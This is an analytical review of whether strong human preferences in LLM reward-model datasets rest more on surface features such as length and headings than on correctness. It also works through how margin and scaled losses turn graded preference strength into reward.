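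Rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones led participants to ask for the advice less, follow it less and answer more accurately, but they still declined to answer far less often than people who had no AI. This evidence is about following advice, not choosing between responses, but it suggests that paying raters for accuracy, instead of a fixed amount per pair, could reduce the appeal of a fluent mistake without removing it.

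Access to search results had mixed effects in *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses*, a small experiment in which fifteen people judged whether a chatbot's answers were correct. It raised the share of correct answers they recognised from 70% to 77%, but the average number of wrong answers they accepted also rose, from 1.00 to 1.47, an increase that narrowly missed statistical significance. Judging each answer took about twice as long, 82 seconds instead of 39. Participants who followed more links tended to accept fewer wrong answers. This may mean that reading the sources helped where glancing at the results did not, or that more careful participants both followed more links and judged answers better.

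Correctness can also count for more when raters have to look for errors before giving an overall verdict. Hosking and colleagues collected quality ratings from two groups, one of which had just checked the responses against a list of possible errors. That group's ratings followed the errors more closely in almost every category. These raters may have noticed mistakes that the others missed, or wanted their overall rating to match the errors they had already marked.

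## Whether strong preferences rest on surface more than weak ones

Unlike arena votes, a few datasets show how much better raters judged the preferred response to be. Raters either graded that difference directly or scored both responses, so it can be calculated from the scores. If people feel strongest about superficial differences, surface features should matter more, relative to substance, in strong preferences than in slight ones.

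### Ratings that follow correctness

The best evidence against the suspicion comes from *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). About 1,000 US-based raters scored five qualities of each response from 0 to 4, and the final dataset has 21,362 responses, two to each request. The table gives each measure's correlation with the helpfulness score in HelpSteer2 and in HelpSteer, an earlier dataset with responses from a weaker model.

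| Measure | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 |
| Length in characters | 0.195 | 0.085 |

The square of a correlation is the share of variation in one measure that a linear relationship with the other explains. In HelpSteer2, that share is 89% for correctness and under 1% for length. Wang and colleagues think correctness became more important because newer models rarely write incoherent answers, so factual errors now distinguish good responses from bad ones. They also conclude that verbosity influenced these raters less than it influenced earlier raters.

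Those scores describe single responses. To measure strength of preference, Wang and colleagues had raters grade the same pairs for HelpSteer2-Preference. When raters graded one response "much better" overall, the two helpfulness scores differed by 3 or 4 points on a scale from 0 to 4 in 93.4% of cases. When they graded it "slightly better", the most common difference was one point (58.0% of cases).

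So strong preferences go with large gaps in helpfulness, and helpfulness goes with correctness. Two measures that both correlate closely with a third can't be unrelated to each other. If gaps in correctness follow gaps in helpfulness as closely as the scores themselves do, the graded preferences must correlate with the correctness gaps at 0.71 or more:

0.943 × 0.902 − √((1 − 0.943²)(1 − 0.902²)) ≈ 0.71

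The 0.902 correlation between the preference grade and the helpfulness gap covers the whole scale from −3 to 3, so it reflects agreement about both which response was better and by how much. The 93.4% figure is better evidence about strength of preference.

### Why the figures may be too high

In each task, the same person scored both responses for helpfulness, correctness and the other qualities, and then graded how strongly they preferred one. Someone who had just given one response a 4 and the other a 1 would look inconsistent if they then ticked "slightly better". The 93.4% therefore partly measures how consistent people's answers are within a task.

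The halo effect could also inflate the correlation between helpfulness and correctness scores. A rater who likes the layout of the long February response might give it 4 for helpfulness and then 4 for correctness without checking the date. If every rater reused the helpfulness score in this way for every response, the two scores would correlate perfectly even though correctness had influenced neither.

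The published figures contain a hint of such shared error. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, raters agreed at 0.791 on helpfulness and 0.793 on correctness. By a standard formula, the average of three such ratings has a reliability of about 0.92. If the errors in the two averages were unrelated, the averages should correlate at no more than about 0.92, but the reported correlation is 0.943. The calculation is rough, but the true limit is probably lower, because Wang and colleagues calculated agreement after keeping only the three most similar ratings of each response.

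The halo effect also makes the comparison between correctness and verbosity unequal. A good impression of a response would raise its correctness score but not necessarily change its verbosity score, because "correct" is praise and "verbose" is mainly a description.

The character count doesn't depend on anyone's impression, so its correlation of 0.085 is stronger evidence. But that correlation is calculated across responses to very different requests. Suppose two answers to an easy question have 20 and 40 words and score 3 and 4, while two answers to a hard question have 400 and 600 words and score 1 and 2. The longer answer to each question scores higher, but across all four answers, longer ones tend to score lower. Detecting a preference for longer answers therefore requires comparing responses to the same request.

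### What counted as "much better"

Some of the link between strong grades and correctness comes from the HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines, which reserved "slightly better" for pairs equal in correctness. Raters who followed them would have graded preferences based on clarity, formatting or taste as slight, however strongly they felt. Raters were also told to penalise unnecessary verbosity and to prefer the shorter of two otherwise tied responses, so the weak association with length may partly reflect these instructions.

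Two correct responses could get the top grade, a 3, if there were "major differences in readability and formatting" between them. Yet even a serious failure could get only a 2, the middle grade ("better"), as when one response was wrong and the other merely misleading.

The sample comparisons in the guidelines show how hard it can be to tell what a strong grade is based on. In the "much better" example, the request is for four ways to increase oxygen emissions, labeled with lower-case letters starting from d. The losing response uses capitals and recommends exercise, which consumes oxygen. The model justification mentions the capitals first and the false claims second. Using capitals is an error of substance because it violates an explicit instruction, but a rater can spot it as easily as a missing heading and could give the top grade without noticing the mistake about exercise.

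### Length on a hundred-point scale

Raters in PRISM, the dataset from 75 countries, had no rule about which differences deserve a high score. For each opening message, they rated responses from up to four models on a scale from 1 to 100. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 of these ratings from 1,396 people. They compared only responses to the same message and adjusted for which model wrote each response and where it appeared on the screen.

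Of the twelve features measured, length was most strongly associated with a response's score. A response one standard deviation longer received 5.56 more points. For each standard deviation, similarity in topic to the message was associated with 3.69 more points, lists and headings with 1.93 more, and refusals or disclaimers with 2.14 fewer.

This result is compatible with HelpSteer2's, although the two appear to conflict. Chen and colleagues avoided the pooling problem, and their raters had no instructions to penalise verbosity. The responses were also much shorter, with a median of 57 words, against an average of nearly 1,500 characters in HelpSteer2. Many of the longer responses in PRISM may have been more complete. In written comments, 24% of participants asked at least once for more detail, and only 7% asked for something shorter. On the French arena too, length mattered most among short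 responses.

Length, lists and headings, positive sentiment, praise for the user and refusals together added only three percentage points to the explained variation in ratings within a conversation, and refusals are not really superficial. Which model wrote the response and where it appeared accounted for 19.5% of the variation. Seven measures of qualities participants had been surveyed about, such as relevance and coherence, brought the total to 22.6%. The other five features then brought it to 25.6%, leaving about three quarters of the variation unexplained.

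An average of 5.56 points is also modest given that the best and worst responses in the median conversation were 52 points apart. When participants later compared two responses from a single model, one standard deviation of length was associated with a difference of only 1.84 points. Some of the original association may therefore come from differences between models that the adjustment missed, or people may care less about length as a conversation goes on.

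These figures don't show whether length produces strong preferences, because the regression fits one slope to all the ratings and quite different patterns can give the same slope. Suppose a longer response always gets 5 extra points, while a wrong answer loses 60. Length then decides close contests, and every large gap comes from an error. Now suppose that length makes no difference nine times in ten and adds 50 points the tenth time. The average is again 5 points, but length now causes many of the strongest preferences. Chen and colleagues didn't check which pattern their data resemble, and they had no measure of factual accuracy. Their proxy for informativeness counted numbers and capitalised words, which a false answer can contain as easily as a true one.

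Their analysis does confirm that features can affect the size of a rating without changing which response wins. They used each person's other conversations to estimate how much weight that person gave to features such as length. Adding these weights made predictions of the ratings slightly more accurate, but didn't detectably improve predictions of which response the person would rate higher.

People also differed in how they reacted to length. The average effect was 0.23 of a person's usual spread of ratings, and the standard deviation between people was 0.17. If the individual effects follow a bell curve, about 9% of people would rate longer responses lower.

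### Reversing which document was longer

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of lawyers, comes closer to isolating length, though it recorded choices without grades. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote documents for 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, which the researchers set by asking for excellent, good or intermediate analysis, precision and completeness. Practising lawyers then made 1,530 comparisons between levels and chose the document meant to be better 66.9% of the time. The document meant to be better was also longer in 99.3% of pairs, so these choices alone can't separate quality from length.

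Yang and colleagues divided the pairs into four equal groups by the difference in length.

| Difference in words | Lawyers choosing the higher-quality document |
|---|---|
| 3–337 | 64.0% |
| 337–595 | 67.1% |
| 596–961 | 70.7% |
| 962–3,171 | 65.7% |

The lawyers chose the longer document barely more often in the group with the largest differences in length than in the group with the smallest, and the researchers found no reliable trend. In the Bradley–Terry model, a larger share of choices means a larger score gap, so the longer document's share should have kept rising if greater differences in length had strengthened the preference for it. The lawyers may have noticed which document was longer without caring by how much.

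In a follow-up, 12 of the lawyers repeated 300 comparisons after the researchers had reversed the difference in length. For example, if the excellent document had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,100, the model wrote a new weaker document of about 1,900 words. The share of comparisons in which the lawyers chose the excellent document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

To estimate how much of the original advantage came from length, Yang and colleagues assumed that being longer helps a document exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. If Q is the advantage from everything else and L is the advantage from length, then:

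before: 0.5 + Q + L = 0.703

after: 0.5 + Q − L = 0.437

This gives 0.133 for L and 0.070 for Q, so about 66% of the excellent document's original lead over an even split was associated with its length. With only 12 lawyers, anything from roughly 44% to 94% would fit the results. Yang and colleagues don't treat the whole 66% as bias, because the model could have used the extra words for useful analysis, making the new documents better as well as longer.

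The experiment is good evidence that length, or something that comes with it, can change which response experts choose, but poor evidence that length makes them feel strongly. When length and intended quality favoured different documents, the lawyers split 44 to 56, close to what indifference would produce. Lawyers who all felt strongly but disagreed could also split this way, and only grades of preference strength would show whether they did.

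The method of judging also seems to matter. On alternate tasks, the same pool of lawyers scored each document against a checklist that legal experts had written for the task, instead of choosing between two documents. With the checklists, the higher-quality (and nearly always longer) document scored higher only 54.2% of the time. The checklists may have missed real merits that a lawyer comparing whole documents would recognise. But checklist scoring took a median of 4.7 minutes and comparison took 1.9, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that comparison may have been faster partly because lawyers took shortcuts, such as favouring the longer document.

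### Headings among clear preferences

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants compared two responses to a question they had once asked ChatGPT. The same model wrote both, but it had access to personal information about the participant when writing one of them. To study strong preferences, the researchers took the 291 pairs in which someone had called one response "much better" and fitted a model to predict the winner from twelve features.

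The two largest coefficients were for presentation. One standard deviation more headings multiplied a response's odds of winning by about 1.9 (coefficient 0.646), and greater relative length multiplied them by about 1.8 (0.571). The next largest coefficient, 0.386, was for how relevant the personal information was to the question.

This seems to fit the suspicion, but the researchers left out the slight preferences because people had repeated them less consistently. There are therefore no coefficients to compare for the roughly 380 pairs graded "slightly better", and headings may predict those choices even better. The features also overlap, since a response that makes good use of personal information may need more words and more sections. And the researchers had selected pairs whose content differed because of that information, so the results may not apply to a pair like the two February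 responses, where one answer is wrong.

The analysis is useful mainly as half of a comparison. Fitting the same model to the slight preferences would show whether headings and length matter more when people feel strongly.

### Whether strong preferences are more reliable

If strong preferences came from careful judgment and weak ones from passing impressions, raters should agree more about the strong ones. The HelpSteer3 audit by Khorasani and colleagues seemed to support this. The withheld judgment always matched the others when their average grade was above 1.5, and matched them 96.35% of the time otherwise.

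The perfect score, however, follows from how Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) filtered the dataset in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They kept the three most similar grades for each pair and dropped the pair if those three spanned more than 2 points. The scale has no zero, so raters who disagree about the winner are at least 2 points apart, at 1 and −1. A pair with a lone dissenter passes the filter only if the dissenter grades −1 and both of the others grade 1, because a 2 from either of them would make the span 3. Whenever the other two raters average more than 1, the third must therefore agree with them about the winner.

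The audit's counts match this explanation exactly. Its 2,467 pairs produced 7,165 usable judgments. A pair on which all three raters agree supplies three judgments, because any one of them can be withheld. A pair with a dissenter supplies only one, because the test requires the remaining two to agree. These rules give 7,165 judgments if 2,349 pairs were unanimous and 118 had a dissenter, and 118 is also the number of mismatches in the low-grade group. The audit therefore can't show whether strong preferences are more reliable, because the data no longer included any pair that could have counted against the idea.

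Wang and colleagues had filtered HelpSteer2-Preference in the same way. In their example, they would exclude a pair graded −3, −1, 2 and 3, where two raters thought one response was "much better" but disagreed about which. If differences of taste over length or tone often divide raters like this, the filter removes many of the strong preferences that rest on surface features and keeps the ones that raters share.

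The repeated judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* don't have this problem, because each person was compared only with their own earlier choice. Strong preferences lasted somewhat better than slight ones, though the difference could be chance, and more than a quarter of the strong preferences didn't last three days. Petty and Cacioppo's theory predicts that opinions based on cues fade faster than opinions based on arguments, so it would help to know whether the lost preferences were mostly for longer responses with more headings, but the paper doesn't report this.

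Grades are also hard to compare between people because some groups of raters give more extreme grades than others. In HelpSteer3, the overall grades for general, science and programming requests cluster around 2 and −2, while those for requests in languages other than English cluster around zero. One company supplied the raters for the first three kinds of request and another supplied the rest. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first company may have trained its raters to give firmer judgments, though the multilingual requests may also have been easier, so the responses differed less in quality. An analyst who pooled all the grades could mistake a company's grading habits, or a difference between languages, for a difference in how strongly raters felt.

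Response times and agreement among raters have a similar weakness as signs of how strong a preference is. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore compare these signs only within groups that should be alike, such as one rater's judgments, and use only the ranking within each group. This makes the measure of strength more trustworthy but doesn't show what strong preferences are based on.

Even reliable strong preferences could rest on surface features. In the legal comparisons, a lawyer who ignored the content and always picked the longer document would look like the best judge in the study by any test of reliability. That lawyer would agree with every other lawyer who did the same, repeat each choice exactly, and pick the document meant to be better 99.3% of the time. The real lawyers picked it 66.9% of the time.

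### Why raters' explanations don't settle it

Wang and colleagues collected people's written reasons for their preferences, averaging about 100 words, and used a language model to classify the topics discussed in 6,618 of them. The table gives the share that mentioned each topic.

| Topic | Share of explanations |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness or understanding | 77.5% |
| Correctness or completeness | 61.4% |
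| Coherence or clarity | 30.3% |
| Verbosity or brevity | 23.6% |
| Complexity or simplicity | 8.0% |
| Friendly, persuasive, authoritative or similar style | 5.9% |
| Agreement with the user or imitation of the user's style | 1.4% |

The low figures for style and agreement may mean that the instructions to focus on substance worked, as Wang and colleagues infer, but they may also reflect what raters thought a good explanation should include. The raters had read a list of priorities with correctness near the top. Only 0.3% of them mentioned an authoritative tone, but it may have influenced others without their noticing. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, people reported fewer factual errors in assertive responses, although the researchers found no fewer. A rater influenced this way would sincerely write that the response was more accurate.

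The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people have little access to the causes of their judgments and explain them with whatever theory seems plausible. Chen and colleagues cite that argument, along with a later study in which people explained choices they hadn't made, and checked it against behaviour. After each conversation, PRISM participants rated their preferred response on seven qualities, such as being factual and informative, and rated how much each quality had mattered to their choice.

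The reasons participants gave followed their own impressions much more closely than they followed response length. The association between seeing a quality in a response and giving it as a reason was 0.55, on a scale where 1 means the two rise and fall in step. The association between the reason given and how much longer the chosen response was than the others was 0.045, and it fell to 0.026 after accounting for impressions.

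Length probably had its effect earlier, when participants were forming an impression of the response. They rated longer responses as more factual and informative, and responses with lists and headings as more helpful. Those associations were also small, at 0.09 and 0.07, and a longer response may really have contained more information. Still, a person who thinks a response is informative because it is long will honestly give "informative" as the reason, even though length caused that impression.

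Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings, and those who had asked for longer ones gave it more. Their rankings of the seven broad qualities before they started didn't predict how much weight they gave to length. So a developer who wants to know whether length is driving strong grades would probably learn more by asking about it directly, as in "Would you still prefer this if it were half as long?", than by asking for a reason.

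Each explanation in HelpSteer2-Preference accompanies a grade, so a researcher could also compare how often people mention correctness, formatting or length at each level of strength. Wang and colleagues reported only the totals. The comparison would be limited to perceived reasons, and the guidelines would bias it towards correctness for strong grades, but it would be easy to make.

### The missing comparison

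None of these studies compares the influence of surface features and substance at each level of preference strength. HelpSteer2-Preference grades the strength of preferences but has no independent check of correctness. PRISM has detailed ratings but no measure of accuracy. The lawyers did not grade the strength of their preferences, and the study with the coefficients for headings left out slight preferences.

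The analysis itself would not be complicated. It needs pairs of responses that raters have graded from −3 to 3, a count of surface features such as headings, and a score for correctness from experts who see the text without its formatting. Let S be how much more correct response A is than response B, and F how many more headings it has. For each grade k, a regression can then estimate:

log-odds that A's grade is at least k = a + bS + fF

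where a, b and f take different values for each k. With k set to 1, the left side is about whether A wins at all. With k set to 3, it is about whether A is "much better". The quantity to watch is f/b, the influence of headings relative to correctness.

Suppose b is 1.5 and f is 0.3 for winning at all, so the ratio f/b is 0.2. If b is 2.5 and f is 0.25 for "much better", the ratio falls to 0.1, and headings matter half as much relative to correctness when preferences are strong. If strong preferences rest on surface more than weak ones, the ratio should rise instead. Headings and errors have no common unit, but this doesn't affect the comparison, because counting headings in pairs would double both ratios. The test can't establish whether headings or correctness matters more in absolute terms.

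A partial version is possible without experts. At least three people judged most pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference, so an analyst with the individual records could take the correctness scores from one rater and the grade from another. One person's halo effect could then no longer link the two. A bias that both raters share would remain. For example, if assertive responses seem more accurate to everyone, their correctness scores would still be too high.

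The most informative pairs would be ones like the February responses, in which the correct answer is plain and the wrong one is long and neatly formatted. In most collections, better models write responses that are both more accurate and better presented, so either quality could explain a high grade. When accuracy and presentation favour different responses, each rater's choice shows which mattered more, and the grade shows how strong the preference was. Such pairs may be rare in existing data, but researchers could make them by adding formatting to wrong answers and removing it from correct ones. The instructions would also need to let raters decide what "much better" means.

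Asking raters afterwards whether they had noticed the error would then help explain why some graded the wrong answer "much better". On the detection account, almost all of them should have missed the error, and telling them about it should reverse their preference. Any rater who noticed that February 1900 did not have 29 days and still strongly preferred the response with the headings would care more about presentation than about the answer.

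## How strength-weighted training turns intensity into reward

Ordinary reward-model training ignores how strongly raters prefer a response, even when they have graded their preferences, so "much better" changes the scores as much as "slightly better". Strength-weighted training can help either the correct February answer or the wrong one, depending on which raters feel strongly and on the formula it uses.

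### Three losses

Let Δr be the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, and let m be the grade, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". Training can minimise any of these penalties, which researchers call losses:

ordinary loss: −log σ(Δr)

margin loss: −log σ(Δr − m)

scaled loss: −m log σ(Δr)

Meta used the margin loss for its Llama 2 models, and Wang and colleagues introduced the scaled loss in HelpSteer2-Preference.

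The margin loss subtracts the grade from the gap before calculating the penalty, so a pair graded 3 needs a gap of 4 to get the penalty that the ordinary loss gives for a gap of 1. The scaled loss multiplies the ordinary penalty by the grade, which is like putting a "much better" pair into the data three times.

How much a comparison changes the scores depends on its gradient, which is how fast the penalty falls as the gap between the scores widens. The gradient's size is 1 − σ(Δr) for the ordinary loss, 1 − σ(Δr − m) for the margin loss and m(1 − σ(Δr)) for the scaled loss. Suppose a reward model already scores the short February answer 1 point above the long one, and a rater grades the short one "much better". The gradients are then about 0.27, 0.88 and 0.81. Both weighted losses push the scores apart about three times as strongly as the ordinary loss does, but they behave differently at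 other gaps.

| Current gap | Ordinary | Margin (m = 3) | Scaled (m = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The margin loss keeps pushing the rewards apart long after the order is right. At a gap of 3, it still pushes with half its maximum force, while the scaled loss has almost stopped. When the order is badly wrong, the scaled loss pushes nearly three times as hard as the margin loss, whose force on a single comparison can't exceed 1.

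Wang and colleagues object that when the model already ranks a "much better" pair correctly by 1 point, the margin loss still gives a high penalty (2.13, against 0.94 for the scaled loss). They worry that this could move the model away from correct predictions. For that pair alone, the penalty only widens a gap that is already in the right direction. Any harm would have to come through other pairs, since the same network scores them all and widening one gap can change another.

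### When raters disagree

If raters disagree about a pair, the choice of loss can decide which response gets the higher score. Call the responses A and B, and let Δ be A's score minus B's. Let W_A be the sum of the grades from everyone who preferred A, and W_B the sum from everyone who preferred B. The scaled loss for the pair is then:

−W_A log σ(Δ) − W_B log σ(−Δ)

The votes for A push the gap up with a force of W_A(1 − σ(Δ)), and the votes for B push it down with a force of W_B σ(Δ). The scores settle when these forces are equal, which happens when σ(Δ) = W_A / (W_A + W_B), or:

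Δ = log(W_A / W_B)

In effect, each rater casts as many votes as their grade. The ordinary loss gives the same formula with every grade set to 1.

Suppose 60% of raters slightly prefer the correct February answer (grade 1) and 40% strongly prefer the showy wrong one (grade 3). Under the ordinary loss, the correct answer scores higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The scaled loss weights each share by its grade, giving 0.6 × 1 and 0.4 × 3, so the gap becomes log(0.6/1.2), or −0.69, and the wrong answer scores higher.

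Now suppose, as the detection account predicts, that 30% of raters find the error and strongly prefer the correct answer, while 70% miss it and slightly prefer the polished one. The ordinary loss gives log(0.3/0.7), or −0.85, so the wrong answer gets the higher reward. The scaled loss gives log(0.9/0.7), or +0.25, so the correct answer does, because the raters who found the error now count for more.

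The margin loss does not count votes by strength in this way. In the first case, the scores settle where 0.6σ(1 − Δ) = 0.4σ(3 + Δ), at a gap of about +0.40, almost the same as with the ordinary loss. In the second case, the gap is about −1.31, which is worse for the correct answer than ignoring the grades.

This happens because the margin loss limits how hard each comparison can push the scores. When the two scores are equal, a "much better" vote pushes with a force of 0.95 and a "slightly better" vote with 0.73, so one strong vote is worth only about 1.3 slight ones. A strongly convinced minority therefore needs more than about 43% of the votes to outweigh a mildly convinced majority under the margin loss, compared with just over 25% under the scaled loss. In the second case, the 30% who found the error are already pushing almost as hard as the margin loss allows. The other 70% have more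 votes, and each of those votes keeps pushing the polished answer towards a clear lead, so the gap grows in its favour.

### The condition for amplification

The total strength on each side is the number of votes, n, times the average grade, g. The scaled loss's result therefore splits into two parts:

Δ = log(n_A / n_B) + log(g_A / g_B)

The ordinary loss would give the first part, and weighting adds the second. Weighting moves the scores towards the showy response if the people who prefer it give higher grades, on average, than the people who prefer the correct one. In the two cases above, one side's average grade is three times the other's, so weighting shifts the gap by log 3 (about 1.10), but in opposite directions. If both sides have the same average grade, weighting changes nothing, even if every grade is a 3 and the showy response wins 90% of the votes.

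Disagreements about which response in a pair is better don't reach training in HelpSteer2-Preference. Wang and colleagues filtered out widely disputed pairs. Pairs with two slight preferences one way and one the other passed that filter, but were dropped because their average rounds to zero. In every remaining pair, all the retained grades favor the same response.

Conflicts can still arise between pairs. For example, the plain, correct answer might win slightly in 60 pairs, while a showy, wrong one wins strongly in 40 others. If the reward model can't distinguish the two groups because it can't check the facts either, it has to give all 100 pairs roughly the same gap, and the formula applies to them together.

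Weighting can also amplify a surface feature when nobody disagrees. Imagine some pairs that differ only in formatting, where everyone prefers the formatted response, and others that differ only in correctness, where everyone prefers the correct one. With no dissenting votes, all three losses would keep widening the gaps as long as training continued. Suppose training ends when the push on each kind of pair has fallen to 0.27. If raters gave the formatting pairs a 3 and the correctness pairs a 1, the gaps would be as follows.

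| Loss | Gap from formatting | Gap from correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Scaled | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Margin | 4.0 | 2.0 |

If the two effects are additive, a formatted wrong answer and a plain correct one get equal scores under the ordinary loss. The wrong answer leads by 1.3 points under the scaled loss and by 2 under the margin loss, although no rater preferred a wrong answer. If the grades were swapped, the correct answer would lead by the same amounts.

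Weighting therefore favours a surface feature whenever people report stronger preferences for responses that win on that feature than for responses that win on substance.

### Meta's margins

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its models, describes a test of the margin loss on a helpfulness reward model. Raters had graded each preference on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". Meta tried small margins of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 for the four steps, and large margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The table shows the percentage of held-out comparisons in which the reward model agreed with the rater's choice.

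| Margin | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Large | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

The margins improved agreement with raters most on the strongest preferences, and the large margin slightly reduced it on the weakest. But these percentages don't measure whether the preferred answers were correct. If some raters had strongly preferred showy wrong answers, a reward model that learned the same preference would have scored higher on this test.

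The margins also pushed the scores towards two extremes, and the large margin had the stronger effect. *Llama 2* calls this a "binary split pattern" and warns that the next stage of training, in which the chat model learns from the scores, can be sensitive to such changes.

Meta dropped the margin when training its next generation of models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes this to "diminishing improvements after data scaling" and doesn't mention surface features. Strong preferences may also have become less common. During Llama 2's development, the share of "significantly better" grades fell as the chat models improved, because raters were more often choosing between two good responses.

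Yet Meta still used the grades for Llama 3, training only on pairs that raters had graded "significantly better" or "better" and discarding those with similar responses. This amounts to giving strong preferences a weight of 1 and slight ones a weight of 0, which can be more drastic than multiplying by 3. If a similar filter removed the slight preferences from the first February case, only the 40% who strongly preferred the showy answer would remain, with no opposing preferences to lower its score. In the second case, only the raters who found the error would remain.

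*A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) lists UltraRM, an open reward model, alongside Llama 2 as having used graded margins. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says the most common practice is to keep only the direction of preference, and that using its strength "has not converged as a standard practice". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls a margin a common extension, but its formula uses the same margin for every pair, however strong the preference, so it is not strength-weighted training.

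### What happened with HelpSteer2-Preference

Wang and colleagues compared all three losses on the same 6,766 training pairs, starting from a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters. They tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 requests, each with a better and a worse response. A model gets a request right if it scores the better response higher. One of RewardBench's four categories, Chat-Hard, is particularly relevant to surface features.

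In one set of runs, they trained reward models from scratch. In the other, they began with a reward model that had already learned to predict raters' helpfulness scores from 0 to 4. The table gives the percentage of requests each model got right, and the overall figure is the average of the four categories.

| Loss | Overall, from scratch | Chat-Hard, from scratch | Overall, after ratings | Chat-Hard, after ratings |
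|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5 | 80.3 | 92.7 | 82.9 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 78.5 | 93.0 | 83.8 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 83.5 | 93.7 | 85.7 |

The scaled loss did best on Chat-Hard in both sets of runs. The ordinary loss also improved when training started from the ratings model. Helpfulness scores already reflect how much better one response is than another, so even the ordinary loss benefited somewhat from graded judgments in those runs.

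If strength-weighting had made the reward model more susceptible to presentation, it should have done worse on Chat-Hard. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) lists 456 comparisons in Chat-Hard, 319 of them from the adversarial part of an earlier test called LLMBar. In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) built that part so that the worse response departs from the instruction but tends to have a more polished tone or better format.

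For 134 of these comparisons, Zeng and colleagues paired a weaker model's answer to the real instruction with a stronger source's answer to a similar but different instruction. In the February example, the second answer would be a well-organised account of the year 2000. Another 47 use responses that GPT-4 wrote when told to produce something superficially good but unhelpful or incorrect. They then discarded candidates that ChatGPT-based judges mostly got right and checked the rest by hand.

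Chat-Hard therefore contains attractive wrong answers, though most of them answer a different request rather than get a fact wrong. The scaled loss does better there, which is evidence that weighting by strength did not amplify surface features in this dataset and may have reduced their influence.

The evidence is limited. The scaled loss beat the ordinary loss on Chat-Hard by 3.2 points when training started from scratch and by 2.8 when it followed training on ratings, or about 15 and 13 of the 456 comparisons. For each loss, Wang and colleagues tried three learning rates, tested several saved versions of the model and reported the one with the highest RewardBench score, so some of the differences may be luck. They broke Chat-Hard down by source only for their final model, which added a further adjustment to the scaled one. That model got 88.8% right when the worse response answered a similar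 instruction, but 72.3% when GPT-4 had written a deliberately bad response. They gave no such breakdown for the ordinary loss, so the scaled loss's gain might not have come from the attractive wrong answers.

Weighting by strength did not consistently improve scores in the reasoning category, which tests correct against incorrect mathematics and code. For models trained from scratch, the ordinary loss scored 97.9% and the scaled loss 96.0%. For models first trained on ratings, the ordinary loss scored 95.4% and the scaled loss 96.7%.

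Weighting may have helped on Chat-Hard because the raters' guidelines tied high grades partly to correctness and following instructions. Raters therefore probably gave higher grades to wins on substance than to wins on style. By the condition above, the scaled loss should favour substance. The same loss could have the opposite effect when trained on grades from people who decide for themselves what "much better" means.

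Wang and colleagues also trained chat models directly on the comparisons with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO needs no separate reward model because it scores a response by how much more likely the chat model has become to write it. The models' answers to a standard set of questions averaged 1,502 characters with the ordinary loss, 1,497 with the margin loss and 1,515 with the scaled loss. Using the grades changed the average length by less than 1%, though the researchers didn't report how many headings or bullet points the models used.

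Their best chat model was trained by reinforcement learning on the final reward model's scores. Its responses averaged 2,200 characters, 27% more than those of the model it started from. They did not repeat that training with a reward model that ignored the grades, so it is unclear whether strength-weighting caused the increase.

### Fewer errors, or errors that all point one way

Wang and colleagues argue that weighting should also reduce the effect of people's mistakes. They say people make more mistakes when the preference is slight, because a much better response is easier to recognize, and weighting gives slight preferences less influence.

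Whether this works against surface features depends on what kind of mistakes people make. Suppose people have slight preferences on 100 pairs and get 30 wrong, and have strong preferences on another 100 and get 5 wrong. Under the ordinary loss, mistakes make up 35 of 200 votes, or 17.5%. If strong preferences count three times, mistakes make up 45 of 400 votes, or about 11%, so the weighting helps in this example.

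But suppose the 30 slight mistakes are random, with 15 favouring the formatted response and 15 the plain one, while all 5 strong mistakes favour the formatted response. The slight mistakes cancel out, leaving formatting with a net advantage of 5 votes in 200, or 2.5%. Weighting raises this advantage to 15 in 400, or 3.75%, even though it lowers the overall share of mistakes.

*Llama 2* reports that raters agreed more about strong preferences than about slight ones. This is consistent with slight preferences containing more random error, but it doesn't rule out a shared bias in the strong preferences.

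### Weighting by other means

A developer who uses an ordinary loss can still give strong preferences more influence by choosing which judgments to keep. The simplest way is to drop ties, as analysts of arena votes often do. Suppose 100 people compare two responses, and 30 choose the formatted one, 20 choose the plain one and 50 call it a tie. Without the ties, the gap is log(30/20), or 0.41. Counting each tie as half a vote for each response gives log(55/45), or 0.20, so dropping the ties doubles the apparent preference for formatting.

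Averaging signed grades also weights each vote by its strength. If three raters give the correct February answer +1 and two give the showy one −3, the average is −0.6, which rounds to −1. The showy answer is recorded as slightly better, although most raters preferred the correct one. This repeats the first worked case, except that the weighting happens before training starts, so an ordinary loss can't undo it.

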